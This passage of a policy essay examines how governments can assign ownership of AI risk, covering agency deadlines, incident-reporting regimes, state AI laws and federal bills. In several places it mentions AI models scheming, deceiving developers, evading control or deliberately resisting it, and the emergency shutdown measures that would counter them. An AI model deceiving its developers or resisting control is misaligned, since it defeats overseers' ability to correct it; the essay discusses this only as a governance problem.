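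An agency can therefore meet much of such a duty by commissioning a good report and then not acting on it. Even so, officials who neglect AI can less easily plead ignorance, because their own department paid to have the danger examined. The ten-year cycle is far too slow for AI.

A 2025 Senate bill, which has not become law, sets much tighter deadlines. The Energy Department would have 90 days to begin testing advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days, according to the U.S. Senate text. Congress could ignore the recommendation, but it would have a specific proposal to accept or reject.

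### Defaults, referrals and deadlines

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission owns the risks of household goods by default. Its statute covers articles sold to consumers, except for certain groups, such as cars, medicines and tobacco. When the batteries of hoverboards, a kind of motorised board, began catching fire in 2015, the commission could act without a new law or a dispute over which agency was responsible. In July 2016 it announced recalls of about 500,000 hoverboards, after at least 99 reports of overheating batteries.

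Even a regulator that owns a risk by default can find reasons to wait. The commission must rely on a voluntary industry standard instead of writing its own rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to follow it. It is also doubtful that a chatbot counts as an article, because it is a service and not an object.

A 2016 amendment to American chemicals law requires EPA to take up the problem of a dangerous chemical itself if it refers the problem to another agency and that agency fails to answer or act in time. EPA can make a referral when it thinks another agency could deal with the chemical, by sending that agency a report and asking for a reply. Before the amendment, in 1985, EPA referred butadiene, a carcinogenic gas used to make rubber, to the workplace safety regulator, which issued its final standard in 1996. The other agency can still end the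 matter by formally declaring that it doesn't see the risk EPA described, and EPA can avoid the procedure by never making a referral.

The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board then publishes whether it finds the answer acceptable. This makes a recommendation hard to ignore, but an official willing to be criticised can still refuse it. NHTSA did so after the fatal Uber crash, when it kept developers' safety assessments voluntary.

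A deadline is more effective if something happens automatically when it passes. A company unsure whether its product is a drug, a device or a combination of the two can propose a classification to the FDA. If the agency does not reply within 60 days, the company's proposal becomes binding. The FDA therefore gains nothing by delaying, although it may rush a difficult decision. By contrast, NASA mainly had to write more reports to Congress after it missed its 2020 deadline for finding asteroids.

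Governments could combine these rules for AI incidents. An agency that received a report might have ten days to accept or refer the case, and a named investigator would take any case that nobody accepted.

### Named managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers, who could say that a failure had been a collective decision or that nobody had told them. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, is meant to prevent these defences. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms must keep a map showing who is in charge of what. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, provided it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

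Regulators have punished few people under the regime, but one case involved a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure TSB managed its main supplier properly.

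AI makes "reasonable steps" harder to define. According to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in January 2026 that many in the industry did not know what regulators would expect of senior managers whose firms used AI. David Geale of the FCA replied that managers should show they had understood and controlled the risks in their own areas, and that no new post for AI was needed. The committee still told the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including how much assurance managers need.

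A manager who cannot explain why a complex model refused a particular loan could still show that staff had tested the model on past cases, limited what it could decide, watched for unusual results and kept a way to switch it off. Managers do not understand every decision their employees make either. The greater danger is that managers will protect themselves by collecting certificates from suppliers, and that regulators will accept this as taking reasonable steps.

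### A power that nobody has to use

British banks increasingly rely on a few large cloud computing companies. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The financial regulators can then set rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it. Their rules took effect in January 2025.

On 20 October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted several British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax. When the Treasury Committee reported three months later, the Treasury had still not designated any company. The committee heard no explanation of how the process was going and told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It also found that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA was running stress tests specific to AI.

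The statute may have made the delay easier because it says the Treasury "may" designate a supplier. The equivalent EU law says European regulators "shall" designate critical technology suppliers. Both systems started to apply in the same month, and in November 2025 the European regulators named 19 suppliers, including Amazon's cloud business.

Blame avoidance could explain the British delay, since regulators would be partly responsible for a failure at a designated company, but there are other possible explanations. The Treasury had to gather evidence on companies that regulators had never supervised, and the government was trying to attract investment from the same companies. The regulators also told the committee that their existing rules were sufficient and described their approach to AI as reactive, so they may not have thought the matter urgent.

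### Reports without punishment

All the rules so far attach harsher consequences to neglect. Aviation also makes it less risky for people to be honest. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

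The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, and it removes names before sharing what it has learned. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

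Denmark provides some of the clearest evidence that protection increases reporting. Its air traffic controllers had feared punishment and publicity, and filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory but confidential, and protected people who filed reports from punishment. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year of the new system.

Much of that rise came from minor events that nobody would have reported before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, a more consistent measure, still roughly tripled, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Because the law introduced compulsory reporting and protection for those who report together, these figures cannot be used to work out how much each contributed. More reports also do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

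Under international rules, accident investigators should aim to prevent the next accident rather than apportion blame. American courts cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages, but prosecutors and regulators can still bring their own cases.

Few countries have anything comparable for AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Companies may regret volunteering information. When Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, the police criticised the delay, and the next week the FTC demanded documents about the company's security incidents.

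Pilots have a stronger reason than AI companies to prevent accidents, because they usually die in the crashes they fail to prevent. A company might use an amnesty to keep selling a product it knew was dangerous. Any protection for AI developers would therefore need to be narrow, perhaps covering only prompt reports of unintended behaviour that had caused no serious harm.

### What the state laws assign

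California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most advanced AI models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Whether these laws make anyone own the risk depends on their details.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services, better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. The office must review the report, but it can choose whether to pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Only the attorney general can go to court, where the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the bill gives neither the office nor the attorney general the power to stop a model.

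The law counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a possible catastrophic risk, so a public body now has a duty connected with loss of control. But the threshold for reporting is high. An incident must involve a death or injury tied to loss of control or stolen model weights, harm on the scale of a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at another company would probably not qualify if it hurt nobody and involved no such deception.

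If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell "an authority" that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The California Legislature did not say which one, so the company must work out for itself whether to call the police, the emergency office or someone else. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the penalties.

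An earlier version of the bill had the attorney general run the reporting system, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Moving the system to the emergency office partly separated reporting from punishment, as NASA's system does for pilots. The separation is weak because the office can share reports with other state agencies and the law offers no immunity to a company that reports its own violation.

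LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that to put the law into practice, California must decide how to sort incident reports, among other things, and that the state needs to get better at evaluating models. They defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents, which should at least show whether companies are reporting anything.

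New York comes closer to giving the risk an owner. The state's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the office runs the reporting system, but only the attorney general can enforce the law, and injured people cannot sue under it. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. An office that exists only to regulate AI will struggle to claim that AI is someone else's job, although it could still interpret its rules narrowly.

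Illinois's SB 315 will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit may find a problem that a company would not have reported, but the company could also show the audit to investigators as proof that it had followed the rules.

### Three bills in Congress

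For part of 2026, Congress seemed more likely to remove these state duties than to add federal ones. In June, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a draft of that act could override all three state laws. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was also meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with a national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

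By December there were three major proposals, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding safety standards |
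| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would change officials' incentives most clearly, because someone in government would have to approve a model before it could be released. The regulator would probably become cautious, as the FDA is with new medicines, and perhaps too cautious about useful models. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on outside testers, which would give the regulator someone else to blame if a test missed a danger.

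Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models, so the government could hardly say it had not known about a danger. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so victims of a break-in would not have to wait for an agency to act. It would require incident reports, presumably to the new regulator, and impose civil penalties. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

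The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. All three proposals have another weakness. A power to block a model may go unused, for the same reasons as Britain's power to designate cloud companies, unless the law also says when the regulator must use it.

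### An owner without powers

The main objection to naming an owner is that an agency may get responsibility for a risk without new powers to reduce it. Suppose this happens to the agency in the first example, and the yearly chance of disaster stays at 1 per cent. Its expected blame rises from 1 unit a year to 5, but the public is no safer. The minister who named it gains a scapegoat, and its officials have good reason to spend their time preparing a defence.

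The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could easily end up like this. FedScoop notes that Congress has never formally authorized it, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. A summary of the Great American AI Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) put its annual funding at $15 million and proposed $100 million. If Congress made the center responsible for preventing loss of control without changing its powers, the center could do little more than ask companies for help and record their answers.

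An emergency would require much stronger powers. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes AI systems that deliberately resist control from systems that get out of control by accident, for example because many of them interact too quickly for people to follow. To stop the first kind, officials might have to isolate networks, cut off computing power or, in the worst case, shut down electricity. Doing so could cause enormous harm and would require authority agreed in advance at the level of national security decisions.

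For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. These could also reduce officials' fear of blame. An official deciding whether to shut down a data centre may hesitate, because a false alarm would be expensive and obvious. If the shutdown happens automatically at a threshold set months earlier, nobody has to make that decision under pressure, though whoever sets the threshold will still have to answer for it.

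Legislators do not always need to wait until an agency has the necessary powers before making it responsible for a risk. Congress made NASA responsible for finding smaller asteroids years before funding the search, but the responsibility gave NASA a reason to tell Congress that it could not afford the work. Legislators could shorten that delay by requiring a new owner to state publicly, within a few months, which powers and funds it lacks, and requiring ministers to provide them or explain why not. If a disaster followed, an inquiry could see whether the owner had neglected the risk or had asked for help and been refused.
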